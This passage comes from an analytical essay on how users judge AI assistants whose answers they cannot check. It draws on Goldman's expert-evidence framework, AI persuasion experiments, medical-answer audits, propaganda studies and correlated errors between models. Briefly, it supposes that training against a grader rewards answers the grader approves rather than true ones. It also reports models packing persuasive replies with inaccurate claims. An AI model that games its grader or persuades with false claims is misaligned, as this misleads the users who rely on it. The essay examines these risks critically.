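| Uncheckable | 60 | 20% | 12 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 4.8% | 14.4 | 2.4 |

The user sees an error rate of 1% in the answers she can check, but the true overall rate is 4.8%. Five in six of the assistant's errors are among the answers she can't check. Another 3,000 answers would only give her a more precise estimate of the 1%. From what she has seen, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every uncheckable answer is right, to 20.8%, if every one is wrong.

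The mistake matters when she has to decide whether to follow a piece of advice. Let G be what she gains if the advice is right, L what she loses if it is wrong, and p the chance that it is wrong. Following it is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as L / G < (1 − p) / p.

If she takes p to be 1%, she should follow advice even when she could lose up to 99 times what she could gain. The true figure for uncheckable answers is 20%, which lowers the limit to four times. Even the correct overall rate of 4.8% would mislead her, since it implies a limit of almost 20 times. The checking threshold doesn't help her either, because she has no check she would consider worth making.

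Extending trust this way is often sensible with people. A mechanic who keeps fixing faults the customer can hear probably also knows about the ones she can't. This inference assumes that the same knowledge and skill produce both kinds of answer, and there is some reason to doubt that with a language model. Where a computer can verify answers, developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. In other domains, Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), developers have a second model grade answers against a list of criteria. That training rewards answers the grader approves of, whether or not they are true. A model could therefore be considerably better at the questions that build its reputation than at the ones where people rely on it. The 20% in the example is only an illustration, and the real gap will vary by subject.

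Experiments that directly test whether trust in an AI spreads from one domain to another are hard to find. A good experiment would give two groups assistants that differ only in how well they answer questions the participants can check, then compare how readily each group follows identical advice on a question they can't check. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments come close, but their participants could have checked ChatGPT's answers, and there was no comparison group with a lower opinion of ChatGPT.

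Misplaced trust in human experts suggests a similar risk with AI advisors. *Misplaced trust in expertise*, a philosophical paper, uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who give authoritative advice outside their own field. It also describes people who believed false claims about Covid-19 vaccines because they came from figures such as Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize in medicine. A professional title gives listeners some idea of where an expert's competence ends, but an AI assistant answers questions about tax, tumours and marriage in the same window and tone, without that indication of its limits.

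### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A user who can't judge an answer can still try to judge its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A user who consults a single AI assistant is worse off than Goldman's novice because she usually hears no opposing expert.

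Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't establish from her own knowledge. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other answers none, she can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of mastery, but a weak one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply the same way. A language model's speed and smoothness are no evidence that it is right, because it answers quickly and smoothly even when it is wrong. It can also produce a plausible rebuttal to almost any objection. The user can still follow an argument from premises she already knows, but she can infer little about the assistant from how well it argues.

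Goldman's treatment of agreement is mathematical. Let H be a claim, and let X(H) mean that expert X believes it. When the novice learns X's view, she should multiply her odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H).

If she then learns that a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply them again by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

Suppose experts X and Y are each right 80% of the time, and a user starts with even odds on a claim H. X's support for H raises her confidence to 80%, and agreement from a fully independent Y raises it to 94%. If Y instead believes whatever X believes, Y would agree even when X is wrong, so she should stay at 80%. She should also stay at 80% if Y agrees with X only some of the time, provided Y is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. A user who asks a second chatbot may be close to this position, since models from different companies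 learn from much of the same text. A human specialist who works from the original evidence is far more useful to her.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university or professional body certifies people who have mastered what it considers the basics. An AI has no medical licence, but it has test results and independent audits. These are weaker evidence than credentials, because they apply only to the version tested and the questions in the test.

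On interests and bias, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can often find out who paid for a study. She knows that a company sells her assistant, but not which of its answers, if any, the company has an interest in shaping. The assistant's caring manner doesn't help her judge this either. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, draws on research finding that people look for ability, benevolence and integrity when deciding whom to trust, and argues that a manipulator can create the appearance of all three. Developers can also give an assistant a kind and honest tone without intending to manipulate anyone, and that tone is no better as evidence of motive.

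Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice has. Some statements that only experts can assess today can later be checked by anyone. Only a specialist can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack, and a novice can work this out without learning any astronomy. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see that it works again after a repair.

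A regular user of an AI assistant sees hundreds of results, so its track record is the most plentiful kind of evidence about it. But that record consists entirely of answers the user could check, either immediately or after acting on them. Goldman allows novices to extend their trust from experts with a proven record to the people those experts train, on the assumption that the trainees acquire the same information and methods. Extending trust from a model's checkable answers to its uncheckable ones requires a similar assumption, which users cannot test.

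Some philosophers consider even Goldman's original proposal too hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a direct reply to Goldman, argues that when experts conflict, novices who try to assess the experts' reliability won't dependably reach better-justified judgements. Marchal and colleagues, more constructively, want trust in AI to rest on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour. When users can't check an AI's answers, someone else will have to demonstrate its competence.

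### Obscurity taken for depth

Obscure writing normally counts against its author, but *The Guru Effect* (Sperber, 2010) explains why it seems to help intellectual gurus, whose readers often judge profound what they have failed to understand. A reader who trusts an author expects a difficult passage to have a point worth the effort. If she can't find one, her trust inclines her to think the point is beyond her rather than missing, so her failure to understand makes the author seem deeper. Sperber argues that when many readers do this, a guru's reputation can grow far beyond what the work deserves.

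The plausibility check can't help such a reader, because a passage with no definite meaning doesn't contradict anything she believes. She can only check the source, and those checks already led her to trust the author.

PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (2022) describes an experiment with 10,195 participants in 24 countries. The researchers took two meaningless but deep-sounding statements from the website New Age Bullshit Generator and attributed them to a scientist or a spiritual leader. The supposed scientist appeared in a suit in front of a blackboard of equations, and the spiritual leader in robes against a purple galaxy. Both religious and non-religious participants found the nonsense more credible when it was attributed to the scientist.

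Since the statements meant nothing, the difference must have come from the source and its trappings. The experiment supports Sperber's claim that authority lends credibility to words nobody can assess. It doesn't test his other claim, that obscurity itself makes an authority seem deeper, because no participants read a clear statement for comparison.

AI assistants usually write clearly, and a puzzled user can ask for a simpler explanation as often as she likes. This should weaken the guru effect, but a clear explanation can still be false, and the user may stop looking once she has it. Porter mentions the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that people take a sense of clarity as a sign that they can end their inquiry.

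### Why nobody can score moral advice

People can check a rain forecast the next day, but no event will settle their disagreements about whether euthanasia is wrong or how much they owe their parents. This is a problem even if moral truths exist, because there is still no outcome that both sides would accept as a test. A novice therefore can't verify a moral advisor the way Goldman's novice verifies an astronomer.

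A user can judge an assistant's moral advice by how often it agrees with her own opinions. Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, notes that scientists rate colleagues in a similar way. This works for scientists because their own views are already well informed. On moral questions, an assistant can score well just by sharing or echoing the user's opinions, and she may then trust it more when it disagrees with her.

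She could instead follow the advice and see whether she regrets it. But advice can change the standard she later judges it by (how far AI systems shift moral views is a separate empirical question). Suppose that, over many conversations, an assistant persuades her that independence matters more than family loyalty, and she moves abroad while her father is ill. If she looks back with her new values, she'll think the advice was good, even though she might have considered the move a serious mistake had she kept her old ones.

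Moral advice is in one respect easier to check than medical advice. A patient can't evaluate the pharmacology behind a prescription, but someone who hears a moral argument often has her own views about its premises, such as whether a promise still binds after circumstances change. She can also ask whether the assistant treats similar cases alike and whether she could accept what its principle implies. Mercier and Sperber consider people good at checking arguments in this way. Such checks are least useful when the argument also relies on facts, as most political arguments do.

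### More claims than anyone can check

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasive strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

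Models were most persuasive when instructed to pack their replies with facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than this basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, a style of long, sympathetic conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experimental conditions.

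The researchers then assessed 466,769 of these claims with a language model that could search the web. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when models were told to concentrate on supplying facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Accuracy also fell after a change in training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its claims were accurate about 12.5 percentage points less often.

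Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or almost seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

This partly supports the case for vigilance. People responded more to apparent evidence than to psychological technique, as they should if they weigh arguments. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded them. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. If participants had been catching the false claims, we might expect the model to have become less persuasive, but it didn't become significantly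 so. A rise of 2.5 points is too small to tell us much about whether they were catching them.

Each of these claims could be checked in principle, since the researchers counted only claims that a fact-checker could assess. But under the facts-and-evidence instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or roughly one every 22 seconds in a conversation of average length. Checking them all at two minutes each would take over 50 minutes. Few people would spend that long on a political opinion, so most of the claims were uncheckable in practice.

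These models were trying to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually don't do, and they date from May 2025 or earlier. Participants had no history with them and spoke to them only briefly. A month later, however, between 36% and 42% of the shift GPT-4o had produced remained. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that AI might surpass even the best human persuaders because it can generate large amounts of information quickly. A 2026 paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports in its title that it now does.

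### Health advice

Doctors can find and count errors in medical answers that patients can't detect. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), the audit that Kubsch cites, found that 5% of answers from the safest chatbot and 13% from the worst were unsafe. If unsafe answers came at random, a person who asked twenty such questions would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one from the safest chatbot and a 94% chance from the worst.

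A patient might well not notice that the assistant's advice was bad, because many complaints clear up whatever she does. She can follow bad advice, recover, and count it in the assistant's favour, in which case her experience misleads her more than having no feedback would. Emons's brake shoes example illustrates the same problem.

Those rates are for chatbots from mid-2025 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. Auditors also have to deal with variation in the answers, which is the subject of *Challenges of Auditing* (2026). After a doctor approves one answer, another patient who asks the same question may get a different one.

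Other evidence suggests that people are far from helpless. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 Polish university students a conversation between a user and an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. A third read an accurate version. Another third read a moderately pseudoscientific version, which included the claim that exercise can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The rest read a version with invented science, such as the claim that contracting muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

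Students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at an average of 5.30 on a seven-point scale, the moderately pseudoscientific one at 3.73 and the invented one at 3.36. The researchers had used GPT-4 to write all three in the same style and length, so the students were evidently responding to the content. The difference between the two pseudoscientific versions wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that students noticed something was wrong but couldn't tell how wrong it was. Their willingness to share the conversation didn't differ significantly across the three versions either.

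The study also measured intellectual humility, meaning how readily people admit that their own views and sources might be mistaken. Humbler students found the pseudoscience less credible, with correlations of −0.39 for the moderate version and −0.46 for the invented one. Humility was unrelated to how credible they found the accurate version (−0.04). Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility makes people more skeptical of bad information without making them suspicious of everything. But with 33 students per version, even the largest difference between these correlations is not statistically significant (a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08), so the selective effect is a reasonable hypothesis that needs a larger test.

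The students had no reason to trust this particular assistant, and two of the conversations contained claims that sound strange to an educated reader. A regular user is in a harder position when an assistant that has helped her for months gives her the wrong interval between doses. The number looks plausible, and nothing she already knows makes her doubt it. She might still be humble enough to ask a pharmacist, in which case she could check the answer after all.

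### Whether uncheckable beliefs stay harmless

Mercier and Sperber's general reply to such worries is that beliefs people can't check often remain reflective, and so have little effect on what they do. A reader who takes an obscure philosopher for a genius will seldom risk anything on that belief. Mercier adds that people are even less likely to accept a belief that would lead them into behaviour that would harm them. He also argues that people who accept bad information do so mostly because it fits what they already think, and seldom because they defer too much to the source.

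The political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments fit this account quite well. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in front of a chatbot, and nobody checked whether the participants later voted differently. Opinions about distant moral questions may be similar. Even so, if many people change their opinions this way, the result can be a policy that does the kind of harm to society that Mercier concedes.

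The reply is much weaker when people ask for advice because they intend to act on it. Credence goods are a counterexample, since customers pay for repairs and patients undergo operations that they cannot evaluate. Health questions to an AI assistant are often of this kind. *Challenges of Auditing* cites a 2026 news headline about a lawsuit alleging that medical advice from ChatGPT brought a man "to brink of death". A court may reject the allegation, but it concerns someone who allegedly acted on the advice.

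As Mercier points out, people are wary of acting in ways that would harm them, but this gives them some protection only if they can see the harm. Most people would hesitate if an assistant told them to drink bleach. They have less reason to hesitate if it tells them that a symptom is harmless and they needn't see a doctor, because following this advice saves them time and money. Similarly, a depressed person who believes that exercise can replace psychotherapy may stop treatment and feel that she has found a cheaper alternative.

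Mercier's point about prior beliefs doesn't help much either, because on technical matters people often have no relevant beliefs for the advice to fit, so they either defer to the source or go without an answer. He could fairly say that the user was not careless, since deferring to an assistant with a good record is not undue deference, but she would still have taken the wrong dose.

A shortage of reported injuries may not mean that uncheckable advice does little damage, because people can complain only if they connect the harm to the answer. Someone who chose a slightly worse treatment, or fell out with her sister over an argument she could have mended, usually can't know what would have happened otherwise.

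## When one source answers most questions

A person who can't check an answer may still learn that it was wrong when somebody contradicts it. Her sister, a nurse, might question the dose, or a newspaper might report that the supplement does nothing. Under information dominance she loses much of this protection, because she hears little from other sources. Her plausibility check also weakens, because the beliefs she compares new claims with increasingly come from the source she is checking.

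The evidence for limited media effects comes mostly from countries where many sources compete, so it matters why the effects were small. Listeners may have resisted the messages, or opposing messages may have cancelled each other out.

### Resistance or cancellation

Suppose two opposing campaigns each change the minds of 100 people in a town of 1,000. A pollster finds a net change of about zero and may conclude that campaigns don't work, although 200 people have changed their minds. If one campaign runs out of money, the other produces a net change of 100. Now suppose that people resist, and each campaign persuades only two of them. The pollster again finds no net change, but if one campaign stops, the other produces a net change of only two. While both campaigns are running, the pollster can't distinguish these two cases by measuring net change.

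The political scientist John Zaller set out an influential model of the process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He called it the Receive-Accept-Sample model. As Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model* summarises it, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to come across messages about it and understand them. People also resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough about the context to notice the conflict. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

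P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received).

Attention raises the first factor and lowers the second. With invented numbers:

| How closely the person follows the issue | Receives the message | Accepts it, if received | Changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderately | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Very closely | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The least attentive people in this example seldom change their minds because they seldom hear the message. An AI assistant removes that protection, since users nearly always read the replies to their questions. If people who hardly follow an issue received every message and still accepted half, 50% of them would change their minds instead of 10%. Unless the assistant supplied it, they would also lack the background knowledge that lets others notice when a message conflicts with their values.

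In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), Zaller proposed a version of the model with two opposing flows of messages. In 1996 he argued that the media have very large effects, but that researchers miss them because rival messages offset each other.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, however, because it doesn't account for the results of randomised experiments. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled, voters a campaign didn't contact could hear its rival just as easily as those it did. Comparing the two groups would therefore have shown an effect if contact had moved one voter in ten, but the average effect in general elections was zero.

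One reason comes from the sampling part of Zaller's model, which holds that people answer a political question from whatever considerations come to mind, so each new one should count for less when they already have many. If a canvasser gives a voter one more point in favour of a candidate, the favourable share rises from 50% to 51% if the voter has already heard 20 points on each side, but to 67% if they have heard only one on each side. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have usually heard less and can't simply follow their party. Resistance could explain this too, because a voter without a party to follow has less reason to reject a message. On either explanation, people are easiest to persuade on questions they have heard little about, and these include many of the questions they bring to an assistant.

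In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), published two decades after his book, Zaller defended the core of the model but conceded that he had overstated how much political leaders shape opinion. He cited evidence from Gabriel Lenz that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give them little weight when they vote. Such opinions resemble what Mercier calls reflective beliefs. Zaller also listed attitudes he thought leaders had not shaped, including racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes.

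This is weaker evidence that deep attitudes resist influence than it first appears. Zaller says leaders can sometimes change these attitudes but often choose not to try. We can't infer much about how well an attitude would withstand pressure if nobody has tried to change it.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla tested whether committed partisans learn from the other side's news or reject it because it clashes with their politics. They studied regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they selected roughly 800 registered voters who had been watching CNN, a rival channel with more liberal coverage, for less than half an hour a month. Of these, 92% identified as Republicans. They assigned more than 300 to a treatment group and compared them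 with the rest.

The participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Fortune (2022) reports that the researchers paid them to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead, and paid them extra to take quizzes on what they had seen.

After a month, the treatment group knew more about Donald Trump's positions and believed less misinformation about Joe Biden, according to PolitiFact. They were about five percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and about seven points more likely to support voting by post. They did not become liberals, and Broockman said they still liked Trump but thought he could do a better job.

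These viewers accepted some of what CNN told them, even in the last weeks of an election campaign. Their earlier views had depended partly on not hearing it. Broockman and Kalla call the cause partisan coverage filtering, which Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* defines as networks selecting information according to whether it helps their political side. Vigilance gives little protection against this filtering, which can mislead a viewer without any false statements. She can ask whether a report is plausible and whether the presenter is honest, but she can't examine a report that the channel never broadcast.

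The experiment has two limits as a test of dominance. The viewers watched more CNN and less Fox, so the results can't separate the effect of hearing the other side from the effect of hearing less of their own. Paid quizzes also encouraged them to watch closely, which ordinary viewers of a rival channel may not do.

When the payments ended, most participants went back to Fox and the effects largely faded. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch the alternatives. A source can therefore dominate what someone hears even when other sources are easy to reach.

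### Governments that controlled the news

Even propagandists who controlled the news sometimes failed because people didn't trust them. Mercier's example is wartime Germany, where the state ran the press and radio but many people stopped believing its reports as the war went badly. Germans could compare claims of victory with air raids and with letters from the front. Propagandists rarely controlled everything their audience heard, though, and if other propaganda failed for that reason, its failure tells us little about a source that has such control. Four studies of state control measure what happened in other cases.

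Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with and without good radio reception. Reception depended heavily on terrain and distance to a transmitter, which helped them separate the effect of radio from other differences between places. When the Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations switched to Nazi propaganda. By the election of 5 March, less than five weeks later, Nazi support was growing faster in areas with radio.

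The researchers also found that after the Nazis had consolidated power, radio propaganda led to more anti-Semitic acts and denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low. People evidently still compared what they heard with what they believed, even when the state controlled the broadcasts.

In 2015, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported on Germans who had grown up under the Nazis. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people's views of Jews, covering 264 towns. At least half a century after the regime fell, people who had been at school under it were still two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to give extreme answers to a whole set of questions. The difference was largest among people from districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914,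 so existing prejudice again made the propaganda more effective. Schooling was only one part of these people's experience, which also included youth organisations and the war.

Davide Cantoni and colleagues examined a milder case in 2017. Chinese provinces had introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. The researchers surveyed almost 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones. Students taught from the new books had more favourable views of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. This partly supports Mercier, who would expect people to hold such beliefs without acting on them.

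In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of giving people an alternative to a dominant source. They gave about half of 1,800 university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students who received it never used it, and those who did rarely read foreign news. Some students also took quizzes over several months that rewarded them for reading foreign news. They kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge, political attitudes and intended behaviour changed substantially and lastingly.

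The table gives a rough judgement of which of the four conditions held in each study.

| Study | Trust earned by accuracy | Dominance | Repetition | Claims hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi radio | Little sign of it | Growing in early 1933, strong later | Yes | Many |
| Growing up under the Nazis | Respect for teachers more than a record | Strong | For years | Many |
| Chinese textbooks | Perhaps, from other subjects | Strong | Throughout the course | Mostly |
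| Uncensored internet | Not measured | Strong until students read foreign news | Yes, from domestic media | Fewer once students read foreign news |

Dominant sources changed beliefs in these cases, sometimes for life, so people are not generally immune to propaganda. But adults' existing beliefs still mattered, and the effect lasted longest in people exposed as children, when they had fewer beliefs of their own to check a teacher against.

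No group in these studies had come to trust a source because it had answered hundreds of their own questions correctly, so the studies don't show what happens when a dominant source also has that kind of trust. An assistant that misleads its users may have larger effects than the sources studied, because people seek out its advice and have better grounds for trusting it. But its effects may also be smaller, because no government forces people to rely on it or punishes them for looking elsewhere.

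### How much of what people hear comes from AI

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. That figure counts everyone who uses its products at all, including people who don't rely on them for most of their information.

Surveys suggest that few people rely on AI for news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed people in six countries in 2025 and found that 24% used generative AI to get information in a typical week, up from 11% a year earlier. Only 6% used it for news, double the previous year's share. Use has grown since then, but even if the share using it for news had doubled again, it would be about one person in eight.

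People also get AI answers from search engines without opening an assistant. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. But in the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of people who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources, so people may overestimate how often they check.

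Pew's comparison doesn't prove that summaries cause people to click less. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others, and somebody who wants the boiling point of ethanol has little reason to read further. But a user who needs more and doesn't open the sources gets only the summary's account.

Average figures for news also understate how much an assistant can dominate particular subjects. Suppose a woman comes across 500 claims about politics in a month, 25 of them from an assistant, and ten claims about tenancy law, nine of them from the assistant. It supplies 5% of what she hears about politics and 90% of what she hears about her rights as a tenant. Politics is unusual in having many sources, such as parties and newspapers, that compete to contradict each other. She has no such sources for questions about her lease, her rash or an argument with her brother.

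### Whether a second AI would catch the mistake

A cautious user might ask an assistant from another company the same question. This helps less if the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions (0.05 × 0.05). If the second repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions (0.05 × 0.6), which is twelve times as often.

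If the two assistants' errors are independent, an answer they share has less than a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In the second case, they agree on 96% of questions, and their agreement lowers the user's risk of a wrong answer only from 5% to 3.1% (3 ÷ 96). They disagree on the other 4%, and those disagreements reveal two in every five of the first assistant's errors.

The 60% in this example is invented, but a similar number appears in research on the question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the second model is right when the first one is wrong.

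A second set of results from Kim and colleagues helps to fill the gap. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Let e be each model's error rate and b the share of questions that both get wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 0.6b of all questions, and at least one is wrong on 2e − b. So

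0.6b = 0.24 × (2e − b), which gives b ≈ 0.57e.

The second model is therefore wrong on about 57% of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on about 34% of them (0.57 × 0.6). If the same proportions held for assistants that are wrong 5% of the time, an answer both agreed on would have a 1.8% chance of being wrong. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over many pairs of models, most of which were much less accurate than such assistants. Still, it suggests that asking a second AI is worthwhile, but considerably less reassuring than it would be if the two models' errors were independent.

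Better models may share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, they chose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. One possible explanation is that accurate models miss only hard questions, which often have one especially plausible wrong answer. Whatever the reason, a second assistant can't help the user catch a mistake when it gives the same wrong answer.

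The overlap also varies greatly between pairs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, asking each question five times. They measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. Among four pairs they chose to illustrate the range, this share ran from 2% to 47%. If the two models are equally accurate, the second repeats at most about 4% of the first one's errors at the low end and 63% at the high end. The invented 60% is therefore possible, but near the top of the range.

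An ordinary user can't easily tell whether two assistants are independent, even if they seem to have different opinions. Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose answers to open-ended questions differed more in meaning made the same mistakes about as often as other pairs. Pairs shared fewer errors when the models arranged their text more differently, according to a statistical measure obtained by compressing the answers with software.

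Switching to a model from another company doesn't help much either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models and found an average of 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. He then gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate he had predicted from the correlations between pairs. Some of these shared failures may be due to errors in the test's answer key.

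When the assistants disagree, the user faces Goldman's problem of choosing between experts. On a mixture of standard tests, the best of Chen's 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and someone who always knew which model to believe would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained several programs to make that choice, and the best achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement. The questions contained little information about which model would be right.

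Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A tenant who asked several assistants and followed the majority could do worse than by asking only the best one, if she knew which it was.

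Forecasts appear to show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise.

This number exaggerates the overlap. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters knew nothing and said 50% every time, their errors would have a correlation of 1, because the outcome is part of both errors. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, since models count as similar there only when both choose the same wrong answer.

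### Competition and other voices

A company may also deliberately slant its assistant towards its own products. A rival has no reason to copy that slant and may profit from exposing it, so a second assistant should be more useful against one company's bias than against a mistake that comes from training data that all the companies use. This is the strongest part of Mercier's argument that competition keeps sources honest.

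Competing AI assistants can correct one another's errors only if somebody compares their answers, and a user who trusts her assistant has little reason to. Journalists and researchers can do this for her, but they are much more likely to compare answers about elections or famous products than answers to personal questions for which the assistant is her only source.

People also still read newspapers and talk to their families. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that modern media make people unusually stubborn, because they often can't tell where information comes from and can't argue with those trying to convince them. He thinks people are mostly rational in everyday conversation with friends, colleagues and relatives, and change their minds when they should. If he is right, talking to other people is a good way to correct an assistant's mistakes, as long as they haven't all consulted the same assistant.

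His distinction also suggests that a user may be less stubborn with an assistant than with a television channel, even when the assistant is wrong, because she can question it and ask for its reasons, much as she would with a colleague.

The best direct evidence that people keep their independence comes from another part of Spiro's study. He looked at 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved toward the models' later predictions, but also toward what eventually happened. After he allowed for this, he found no significant influence from the models. The study was small, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it can't rule out a modest influence.

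These forecasters were also well protected against dominance by a single source. They published their estimates beside other people's and eventually learned the outcome of every question. Their combined forecasts were more accurate than the models', with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. Someone who asks an AI about her lease doesn't see other people's answers, learn whether the AI was right, or have a more accurate group forecast to consult.

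Other sources also have to reach the person who relies on the advisor. In Chen and Yang's experiment, students who read foreign news passed some of what they learned on to their roommates, but so few students read it, and they passed on so little, that most of the others remained uninformed.

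## How repetition raises belief

A person who gets most of her information on a subject from one source is likely to hear some claims from it more than once. If the source has learned nothing new in the meantime, hearing a claim again gives her little further reason to believe it. She may believe it more anyway because of the illusory truth effect, in which familiarity alone can make a claim that first seemed doubtful seem plausible.

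### The standard experiment

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated the effect in 1977. They gave college students 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and asked them to judge how likely each one was to be true. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the claim that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. Some statements came back in later sessions and others appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose between sessions whether they were true or false, while ratings of the unrepeated statements fell slightly, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018).

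In most later experiments, participants first read a set of statements, often rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements. The size of the effect is the difference in truth ratings between the old statements and the new ones.

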